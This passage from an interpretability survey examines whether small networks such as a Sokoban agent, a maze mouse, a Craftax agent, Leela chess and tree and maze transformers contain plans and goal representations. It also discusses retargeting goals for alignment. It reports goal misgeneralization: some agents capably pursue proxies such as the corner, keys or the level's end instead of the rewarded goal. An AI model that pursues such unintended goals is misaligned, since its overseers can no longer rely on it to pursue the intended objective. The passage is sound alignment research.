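In Sokoban, deciding which box to move first is harder than finding a route for one box, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* doesn't explain how the network decides this. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves steps. The researchers can't yet say how or when it switches between boxes, and the probes didn't show this either.

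Researchers have explained in detail how the network finds its way around walls, which a maze solver also has to do. They have explained much less about how it handles the foresight Sokoban requires, which made the game a better test than a maze.

The 2025 version covered only one trained network. For the conference version, the researchers examined four more, trained from different random starting weights. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each predicted future moves, and again found path channels and plan extension kernels, so the algorithm is unlikely to be specific to one training run. But all five networks have the same design, which processes the board square by square, and the researchers note that a network with a different architecture might learn a different algorithm.

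Some of the network's choices also remain puzzling. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, can make the network choose a different plan even when the change doesn't affect which plan is better.

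## Where is the goal itself stored, and can it be replaced?

An agent's plan doesn't show its goal. A researcher can read from the Sokoban network's path channels that a box will move right twice and then down. The channels don't show why the network moves the box there, or what someone would have to change to make the same network push the boxes somewhere else.

### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed using interpretability tools to make exactly this kind of change. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

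1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever we want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal search process that the network uses to reach its goals.
3. Rewire that process, or set its input, so that it aims at the concept from step 1.

For this to work, a network must store its goal in one place, as the two agents on the five-by-five grid show. Suppose the searcher stores the door's position in one place and checks whether each route ends at the stored position. If a researcher overwrites it with the position of a blue key, the agent will walk to the key, while its information about the walls and its method for comparing routes stay the same. The reflex agent's rules ("step up if the door is higher up", and so on) each refer to the door separately, so the researcher would have to rewrite them one by one.

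Wentworth therefore assumes that the network has a usable internal concept of the thing we want, and that its search is general-purpose, so that it can work towards a different target. He accepts that either assumption could be false. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later critique, argues that a network's concepts of what we care about could be very fuzzy.

If both assumptions hold, we can set the goal directly and no longer have to worry that training taught the network the wrong one, though we still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

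In the comments on the post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the networks we care about will contain a search of this kind. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so the main difficulty is deciding which few plans to consider. If training shaped those decisions around the old goal, a network given a new goal would have few good plans to choose from. Wentworth answered that many rules of thumb depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide whatever the destination is.

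Another commenter gave the chess engine Stockfish as a counterexample. If we asked it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has, its knowledge of which positions are winning would be little help. Shah eventually granted that retargeting might work on a network that repeatedly calls one search routine to solve smaller problems, if we change only the outermost call. He still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training than such a network.

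Both sides were guessing about future systems. Researchers can test part of the question on a small maze-solving network, which is also useful because it learned the wrong goal.

### A mouse that runs to the wrong corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presents real cases of what Hubinger and colleagues had described in their hypothetical red-door example. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. An agent that gets stuck or wanders about shows a failure of capability instead.

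In one experiment, an agent playing a mouse in a maze was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. In another experiment, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line at a random position. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

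A third maze contained keys and chests, and the agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were only a means to the reward.

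More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end, the agent learned to run right and mostly ignored coins placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the maze, as the researchers enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training, the mouse found the cheese more often in ordinary mazes, but it continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a rebuilt version of this maze, with a setting for how often the cheese moves to a random square.

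To separate the two types of failure, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following some arbitrary rule. They average over the possible goals R and the possible rules d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η is how plausible each goal or rule was before anyone saw the path. If the reward is low but p_agent is larger than p_device, they call it goal misgeneralization.

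They tested this on a small grid, scoring each explanation by its negative log-probability, so a lower score means a better fit. When an agent ran reliably to the goal's old position, "pursuing a goal" scored 14.1 and "following a rule" scored 30. When an agent had memorised one route and got stuck after starting elsewhere, "following a rule" fitted slightly better, scoring 69 against 72. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

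Another of their experiments is relevant to where to look for a goal. Their agents have two outputs: the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and it made no discernible difference whether a coin was present. The researchers then let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it.

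The critic's value estimates suggest that the agent wants to reach the wall, while the agent's moves suggest that it wants to go right. Neither indicates a goal of reaching the coin. Researchers who look for a network's goal in its value estimates could therefore be misled, because those estimates may not describe what drives its actions.

Langosco and colleagues did not look for a mesa-optimizer and don't claim to have found one. Goal misgeneralization can occur without any internal search.

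### When does the mouse go for the cheese?

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these maze networks. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and it receives the maze as a colour image. During training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse that the network controls sometimes runs to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

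The researchers ran the mouse through 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of these mazes.

The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when any of three distances was shorter: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. A statistical model using all three predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

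The effect of the last distance, measured in a straight line, is odd because the mouse can't walk through walls and only the number of steps affects its reward. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking. But leaving this distance out lowers the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 points for the distance from the cheese to the corner. The evidence is therefore fairly thin, and they are more cautious about this effect than about that of the number of steps.

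"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" concludes that the network pursues several goals and that context determines which one prevails, much as shard theory would predict. The data would also fit a single preference that weighs closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner. To choose between these descriptions, we would need to know whether the network processes the two influences separately.

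### Eleven channels and one edited number

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers moved the cheese around a maze and viewed the channels as images. In eleven of them, the activations tracked the cheese's position.

They tested this by replacing the activations in these eleven channels with activations from a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed 11% of the time when the position was the same and 40% of the time when it was different. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but also something else.

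The difference is smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its position was random. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese's position doesn't affect the best move at many squares, so the average should be small. Even so, Mini and colleagues judged these results somewhat weaker than they would be if the channels tracked only the cheese.

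In their best-known experiment, the researchers picked a spot in the maze and set the matching activation in one channel, number 55, to +5.5. The mouse often ran towards that spot and ignored the real cheese. They had changed one activation out of 32,768 and retrained nothing. (They chose the value 5.5 by trying different strengths on a single maze.)

The edit didn't always work. To measure its effect, they calculated for each target square

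P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where p₁ is the probability that the mouse makes the first move of the direct path to that square, p₂ the probability that it makes the second, and so on. P is a kind of average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

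These scores are mainly useful for comparing edits with each other, because they don't measure how often the mouse reaches the target square. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would follow the path without deviating only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. The mouse could also stray from the path and still arrive, which the scores don't account for. Putting real cheese on the target square scored higher than any of the edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

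The score was also lower for targets further from the mouse's usual route, which runs from the bottom-left corner towards the top right. The unedited mouse is also unlikely to enter those distant passages, so the researchers compared the scores with and without the edit. The edit raised the average score at every distance. It seems to attract the mouse to the target wherever the target is, but often too weakly to overcome the mouse's tendency to run to the top-right corner.

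### Adding and subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also built two steering vectors. They made the "cheese vector" by running the network twice with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracting the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step.

At the starting square, the result is certain in advance:

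h(cheese) − [h(cheese) − h(no cheese)] = h(no cheese)

Before the mouse moves, subtracting the vector gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from a maze without cheese. The experiment becomes informative once the mouse moves, because the network's activations change while the vector stays the same. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect.

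The "top-right vector" is the difference between the network's activations for a maze without cheese and for a version of that maze with a path to a higher point in the top-right corner. Adding the vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the corner less attractive.

The researchers also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, and in their example both effects appeared. This surprised them, because the network had not encountered such changes in training. It also suggests that the network keeps the two influences at least partly separate, which gives some support to the idea that it has more than one goal.

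### From a place to a direction

The network has to turn a position into a move somewhere after the cheese channels. A participant in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, looked for this step in the last convolutional layer. The participant compared two mazes that differ by a single wall, which changes the way to the cheese from "up" to "right". Channel 121 had very different activations in the two mazes, and further tests showed that high values meant "go up".

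In mazes with the cheese in its training region, a high value in this channel almost always meant that the cheese was upwards. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases where the value was high, but it usually missed the cheese. When a matching channel for "right" had a high value, the mouse went right 98% of the time, but in these new mazes only a third of those cases led to the cheese, and the rest led to the corner.

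The final layers thus appear to follow the direction that these channels indicate in both situations. The error is already in the channels. When the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. These mazes favoured the intervention, because a mouse in the bottom-left corner seldom needs to go up to reach cheese in the bottom right. The result confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it doesn't explain why the channel responds to the path to the corner.

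The researcher guessed that the mouse first learned to run to the corner, then learned to look for cheese, and that training ended before the earlier habit had disappeared. Saved copies of the network from different points in training could show whether this guess is right.

### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

The eleven channels that Mini and colleagues describe as goal representations may hold only a belief about where the cheese is. A real mouse fooled by a picture of cheese runs to the wrong place but still wants cheese. The +5.5 edit could similarly change the belief about the cheese's location without changing the goal.

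Behaviour alone may not settle this, as the thermostat from earlier shows. Its first activation is 20 − T, and it turns on the radiator when this is positive. Suppose the thermometer reads five degrees too low. The activation becomes

20 − (T − 5) = 25 − T

which is exactly what it would be if someone had raised the target to 25 degrees. The room gets equally warm whether someone has changed the thermostat's "belief" or its "goal".

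For the mouse, several results support the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. A vector that removed the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is, but this one seems to remove the information that there is cheese in a particular place. Adding the vector does nothing, which makes sense if the network already represents the cheese and can't represent it twice.

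The mouse also sometimes ignores an edited square, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually ran to the top right anyway. The belief interpretation is incomplete, though, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector didn't have the same effect as hiding the cheese.

It seems better to say that the channels hold the location of a target, and that the preference for cheese lies in the weights that read them. One could reply that this distinction hardly matters for such a simple network. As far as anyone has shown, the network uses the cheese's position only to choose where the mouse goes, so information about the position makes the network favour one outcome over another, which is how this reference has defined a goal representation. But by that standard the brown or yellow pixels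 of the cheese in the input image would count as well, since moving them also redirects the mouse.

To test this, researchers could train a mouse that has two uses for the same information. Suppose each maze has a lamp, and the mouse must reach the cheese when the lamp is green and stay away from it when the lamp is red. They could then write a high value for an empty square into the cheese channels:

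| If the channels hold | Edit under the green lamp | Edit under the red lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A belief about where the cheese is | The mouse approaches the square | The mouse avoids the square |
| The place the mouse is trying to reach | The mouse approaches the square | The mouse approaches the square |

Another useful experiment would put cheese and a gem in the same maze. If a researcher could make the mouse go to the gem while its activations still represented both objects correctly, the researcher would have changed the mouse's goal rather than its beliefs.

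Wentworth's proposal requires replacing the goal itself rather than changing a belief. A false belief can redirect a system for a while, but a capable system would keep receiving evidence against that belief. The system would also make worse decisions about anything else that depended on the same fact. If its goal were replaced instead, it would have no factual reason to correct the new one.

### Changing what a Craftax agent pursues

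The mouse looks for only one kind of object, so its network has little need to store which object it is looking for. A researcher in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) tried retargeting in a richer setting, the full version of the survival game Craftax. The agent in that game earns rewards for many achievements, some of which depend on others. For instance, it needs a stone pickaxe before it can gather iron. Such an agent might plausibly keep a current goal in its activations and replace that goal after achieving it.

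The network was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with about 5 million parameters and a memory of past observations. It trained for a billion steps. The researcher then trained linear probes to predict the next achievement the network would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with.

The probes were very accurate, but probes given only the game's current observation did just as well. An agent that has no wood and is standing next to a tree will probably collect wood, and we can predict this without examining its activations. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not change the agent's goal.

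This result shows only that a linear probe gets no more information about these particular goals from the activations than from the observation. The agent could still store a goal in some other form, or the observation could predict the goal so well that the comparison can't detect a stored one. In Sokoban, by contrast, probes on the activations did far better than probes on the input, which was evidence of a plan.

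The second attempt changed the weights:

1. Train the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, for example one that it earns only by killing cows. Penalise large changes, so that most weights stay close to their old values.
2. Find the weights that changed most.
3. Copy only those weights into the original agent and see how well it now earns the new reward.

Copying 500 to 50,000 of the retrained agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained one. This worked for hunting various creatures, gathering materials, making torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava. When the researcher repeated the training for one reward with different random levels, many of the same weights changed. The weights for hunting zombies overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, which requires similar skills. An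 agent given the weights for two goals at once generally pursued both.

The researcher nevertheless described the agent as having goal-specific reflexes, not long-horizon reasoning. A different set of weights or activations controlled each goal, with some overlap between sets. If the agent had one planning process with a replaceable target, we would expect the same small set to control every goal. The copied weights may only strengthen habits the agent already had, such as mining coal whenever it sees some.

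Even the tasks with several stages don't rule this out. To place stone on water, an agent has to collect stone and then find water, but it could do this with two reflexes instead of a plan: mine stone when carrying none, and place it when carrying some and standing next to water. What the agent sees and carries would trigger each stage without any representation of the next one.

The experiment also doesn't show that the original agent stored a goal in those weights. The researcher created their new values by training on the new reward, so the result shows how small a change can install a different behaviour. The method worked for tasks that were already useful in normal play, but it is unknown whether it could make the agent pursue something that had never been useful to it. The write-up calls the evidence on goal-related weights inconclusive.

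Editing a single activation in the mouse's network looks more like Wentworth's third step than the Craftax method does, because it required no retraining and could direct the mouse toward many different squares. But the edit could only change where the mouse looked for cheese. The Craftax method changed what the agent pursued, though it required training a new set of weights for each goal.

### What does the Sokoban network favour?

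The DRC has something closer to the general search Wentworth had in mind, at least for finding a route for one box. If it has an objective, we might expect to find it in whatever makes the network select one route over another.

The first attempt to find the goal, the 2024 value probe, failed. The 2025 version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* treats the path channels' activations as a kind of value function and notes that this learned value differs from the training reward. Training penalizes every step, but the activations don't reflect the route's length.

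The network usually takes short routes because a short route normally connects the box to the target first and then suppresses competing routes. The researchers predicted that the network would choose a longer route if they gave that route a head start, so they ran the experiment in which it chose a 13-step route over a 7-step one. They describe the network's true value in that case as picking "a valid plan closer to target" over a shorter one.

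The researchers call the difference between the network's rule and the training reward benign, and the numbers support this. Six extra steps incur a penalty of 0.6, while finishing the level earns 10. The delay also reduces the present value of the final reward by about 17% at the network's discount factor. These losses are real, but the network still solves the level, and in ordinary play its rule tends to pick the shorter route.

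I don't think it is useful to call this a misaligned goal. Goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, requires an agent to get low reward while capably pursuing something else, as when the mouse runs past the cheese to an empty corner. The Sokoban network still gets boxes onto targets, but it uses an imperfect shortcut to choose between routes. It would be different if the network sought out routes that connect quickly, for example by moving other boxes so that a route connected sooner even when this delayed the solution, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it does.

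The case is still informative because the researchers studied the mechanism to work out how the network's criterion differs from its reward, then built a situation that reveals the difference. With the maze network, researchers saw the wrong behaviour first and then looked for the cause.

Researchers have found a search process in the box-pushing network, but no separate representation of its objective. The preference for getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the weights that start a route backwards from each target, much as the preference for cheese seems to be built into the weights that process the cheese channels. A researcher could write a false target into the entity channels and see whether a box ends up there, but success would leave open whether the edit had changed the network's goal or only its belief about where a target is. Making the network keep boxes away from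 targets would probably require changing the weights.

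## Do other small networks look ahead in the same way?

If the Sokoban findings depended on one network design, one game or one kind of training, they would be weak evidence about larger models. Researchers have looked for planning in several small networks that differ from the DRC in at least one of these respects.

The closest cases are in the appendices to Bush and colleagues' Sokoban study, which report further evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a small version of the arcade game, and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. A ResNet is a convolutional network without memory, so it has to work out any plan afresh from each picture. The DRC could partly do this too when researchers removed the memory of its path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet on Sokoban, but the result was weaker than for their DRC. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent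 can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Both variations are close to the original, because a ResNet also keeps the layout of the grid and Mini PacMan is also a grid game. Transformers are a harder test.

### A chess network and the move after next

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess program built around a neural network. The program searches through possible moves, and the network suggests which ones to examine. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass and still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 109 million parameters, about 85 times as many as the Sokoban network.

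The network is a 15-layer transformer. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each item in its input. In a language model the items are words or parts of words, and in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board. Components called attention heads copy information between items. Each head computes how strongly to link every pair of squares, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 links.

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation in those puzzles. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes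 it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook makes the third move.

For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the board, such as an extra piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If Leela has computed that the rook will give mate on h4, and stores this result at h4, patching that square should make the knight move less likely.

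They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also excluded the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves land, then patched the most influential remaining square in each puzzle. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

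One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Removing this one link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 links together. Other heads link squares that a particular type of piece can move between, and may help the network work out what a piece could do from its future square. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers cut the links leading out of the third move's square in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

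Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

Together these results are good evidence that information about a later move affects the choice of the first move. But the selection favoured puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the square that the first piece has just reached, often to capture a sacrificed piece. These made up 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, and the effects are weaker when the reply lands elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares alternatives.

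### Longer lines and competing ones

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's square affected Leela's choice in most groups of puzzles. A probe on Leela predicted the seventh move's square better than one on a random network, but its accuracy was low, so seven moves is probably near the limit.

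The head in layer 12 responds most when a player moves a piece to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the player then moves somewhere else. It does so whether these are moves one to three, three to five, or five to seven. Leela may have learned one general step of look-ahead that it reuses at different depths, or it may have learned a template for following up a sacrifice. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect, which makes it harder to argue that this head is part of a general method. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

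Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gives roughly equal probabilities. Patching the square of the third move in B's continuation often made Leela more likely to play A, and vice versa. Leela's choice therefore seems to depend on what each move would lead to. In this respect the evidence for search is better than in Sokoban, where the network rejects blocked routes but hasn't been shown to compare the outcomes of two workable ones.

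### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network's failures. They used a version of the logit lens, a method that skips the later layers and feeds a middle layer's activations straight to the output stage. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

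In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Sandmann and colleagues used the earlier study's criteria for difficult puzzles and collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves. Most of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead appears to work in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square still has an unusually large effect, and a probe can predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Leela seems to fail because its last layers increasingly favour cautious play. To test this, the researchers added a steering vector near the end of the network that reduces the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

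The vector probably does more than remove a block, because it also helped Leela solve about a third of the puzzles in a general set that had not been solved by any layer before. With the vector, Leela solved 519 puzzles in that set that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The experiment supports the idea that a habit of caution overrides the look-ahead, but it doesn't show how the last layers implement that habit.

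This suggests that finding a network's plan may not be enough to predict its behaviour. A researcher who examined only the middle layers would find the correct continuation, show that it affects the output, and still predict the wrong move.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

Researchers have a much more complete explanation of a smaller transformer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The input lists the tree's parent-child links, then a goal and the root at the top of the tree. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network outputs the path from root to goal one node at a time, and it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

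It works backwards, which makes sense in a tree. Going down from the root, one has to choose the right branch at every fork. Going up from the goal, there is never a choice, because each node has only one parent. Here is a smaller tree, with A as the root and H as the goal:

```
        A
      /   \
     B     C
    / \   / \
   D   E F   G
      / \
     H   I
```

To output the first step, the network has to choose between B and C. It builds the route at the last position of the input, where it makes its prediction:

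| Layer | What happens | Route so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each child's position receives a copy of its parent, and the last position receives the goal | H |
| 2 | The head matches H to the link E→H and copies E | E→H |
| 3 | The head matches E to the link B→E and copies B | B→E→H |
| 4 | The head matches B to the link A→B and copies A | A→B→E→H |

The route has reached A, so the network outputs B. It then processes the longer input, which now ends in B, to find the next node.

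Brinkmann and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping activations between trees. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two links above the goal, swapping its output between trees that have the same node in that position should not affect performance. They made the corresponding swap for each head, and the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links. This test is stricter than an ablation, which can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes.

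The number of layers limits how many links a network can climb. The first layer only prepares the links, so a network with L layers can climb at most L − 1, or five in this case. On the small tree, a two-layer network would get from H to E and stop, so it couldn't tell whether E lies below B or below C.

The six-layer network partly gets around this by building several pieces of a route at once. It uses input positions that it no longer needs as working memory, climbs the tree from a different node at each position, and joins the pieces where they overlap. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions with ones from another tree, the network's predictions barely changed for paths of up to five links, but changed considerably for longer ones. In difficult cases, the network also favours children that have children of their own, because a leaf other than the goal is a dead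 end.

The limit applies only to what the network can work out before it outputs the next node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) constructs a one-layer transformer that can climb from any goal to the root if it outputs each node along the way and takes that node as input for the next step. On the small tree it would output E, then B, then A. The Sokoban network instead gets extra depth by carrying its activations from one step to the next.

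### Maps inside maze transformers

In a tree, the links fix the route from the goal upwards. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, gave transformers a similar problem using mazes written as text. Each text lists, in random order, the pairs of neighbouring squares that connect, then gives the start, the target and the shortest path. The networks learned to predict the next item.

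Their best network has 9.6 million parameters and produced exactly the right path in 82.4% of new six-by-six mazes. The researchers trained linear probes on its activations only at the marker just before the path begins. Probes on the second layer could reconstruct the maze's walls, so the network had turned a shuffled list into something like a map before outputting its first step. The researchers also found a head that links the current square to the squares one step away, but they left causal tests for later work.

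In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) did those tests on two larger networks with about 19 million parameters each. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that represent individual connections between squares. When they switched on the feature for a connection that didn't exist, the network could output a path through the wall. Switching a feature off to block a real connection worked less well.

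The difference between adding and removing connections is less certain than it looks, because the evidence for it comes mainly from one of the two networks. In the other, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases and removing one never worked. But the removal tests used longer descriptions than any in its training data, and the network failed on descriptions that long even without an edit.

These edits show that the networks use their maps, but a network could use its map either to work out the whole route before its first step or to choose each step as it comes. Neither study edited a stored route to see whether the network would follow the new one, so the evidence for plans is weaker here than in Sokoban or the trees.

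### How the cases compare

| Network | Training signal | Architecture | Direction of reasoning | Depth of look-ahead | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC | Reward | Recurrent convolutional | From both ends of a box's route | Up to about 50 steps for boxes | Strong for box routes, weak for their order |
| Leela | Move choices of a search program, and game results | Transformer, 15 layers | Information passes from later moves to the first | Three moves clearly, five often, seven weakly | Strong for the third move in difficult puzzles |
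| Tree transformer | Correct paths | Transformer, 6 layers | Backwards from the goal | Five links, more by joining pieces | Strong up to five links, partial beyond |
| Maze transformers | Correct paths | Transformers | Not identified | Not identified | Moderate for the map, none for a stored route |

The depths can't be compared directly. A Sokoban agent may take many steps to push one box along an obvious corridor, while three moves of chess can involve a sacrifice and a forced reply. The Sokoban figure also comes from a probe, but the figures for Leela and the tree come partly from interventions.

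The Sokoban and tree networks have the most in common. Both extend a route one step at a time, repeating that step across layers, and both start at the goal, although the Sokoban network also starts at the box. They plausibly start at the goal because both tasks mark it in the input. A chess position doesn't mark the square where checkmate will happen, so Leela has no obvious place to start. This suggests that the task affects the direction of reasoning more than the architecture does, but four cases that differ in so many other ways can't establish this.

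Leela and the Sokoban network both store information about a future move at the square where that move will happen, so researchers know where to look for it. The tree network instead collects its route at the last position of the input and stores further pieces of the route at positions the network no longer needs.

### Planning without wanting

The training signals differ in a way that matters for goals. The Sokoban network learned from the rewards that its own moves earned. The tree and maze networks learned to imitate finished solutions. For each step, the training procedure tries to reduce

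−ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the next step in the example. Nothing in this formula depends on where the step leads.

Suppose we rewrote the tree examples so that every path led to the leaf next to the stated goal. Training would then reward climbing back from the wrong leaf as much as it had rewarded climbing back from the right one. The network would need much the same look-ahead, but it would reliably miss the stated goal. Imitation can therefore teach a network to plan without giving it any preference about the outcome, because the plan is only a means of predicting the example. The original network also takes its goal from the input, so changing the goal there is enough to redirect it, and without a stated goal it has no task.

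The maze networks show how misleading behaviour can be. The best one reached the target in 99.2% of six-by-six mazes but followed a legal path in only 84.0%. A smaller network, tested on mazes with more forks than it had trained on, reached the target in 94.5% and followed a legal path in 37.5%. The networks were only producing text, so nothing stopped them from crossing walls. A simpler explanation than a strong desire to reach the target is that every training path ended there, so the networks learned how paths end better than they learned to respect walls.

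Leela's training falls between the two kinds. The part of the network that chooses moves learned from games played by a search program with the help of an earlier network, and was trained to match how often the search examined each move. The search favours moves that lead to wins, so winning influences Leela's choices indirectly. A separate output learned to predict the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output gives a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela plays. Leela's estimate of its chance of winning can therefore conflict with its choice of move, much as the critic conflicted with the actor in CoinRun.

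Incorrect training examples don't explain Leela's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles either. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so Leela would have learned to play the solution if these positions had occurred in training.

Networks trained to imitate players may still have goals. The easiest way to predict the moves of a player who wants to win may be to work out which moves win. Whatever makes a network favour those moves is a goal representation as this reference defines it, however training produced it. Training with reward doesn't guarantee a separate goal representation, since researchers haven't found one in the Sokoban network.

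Researchers could test a network trained to imitate players by giving it positions where the best move differs from the one those players would make. Suppose a chess network learned only from strong players who never gave checkmate with a knight. In a new position where a knight could give mate, a network that only predicts what those players would do should play something else. If it played the mate, that would suggest it had learned to pursue the win itself, though it might instead have failed to learn that the players avoid knight mates. To rule that out, researchers could first check that the network avoids knight mates in positions similar to those it trained on.

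## Do language models show goals and plans under the same tests?

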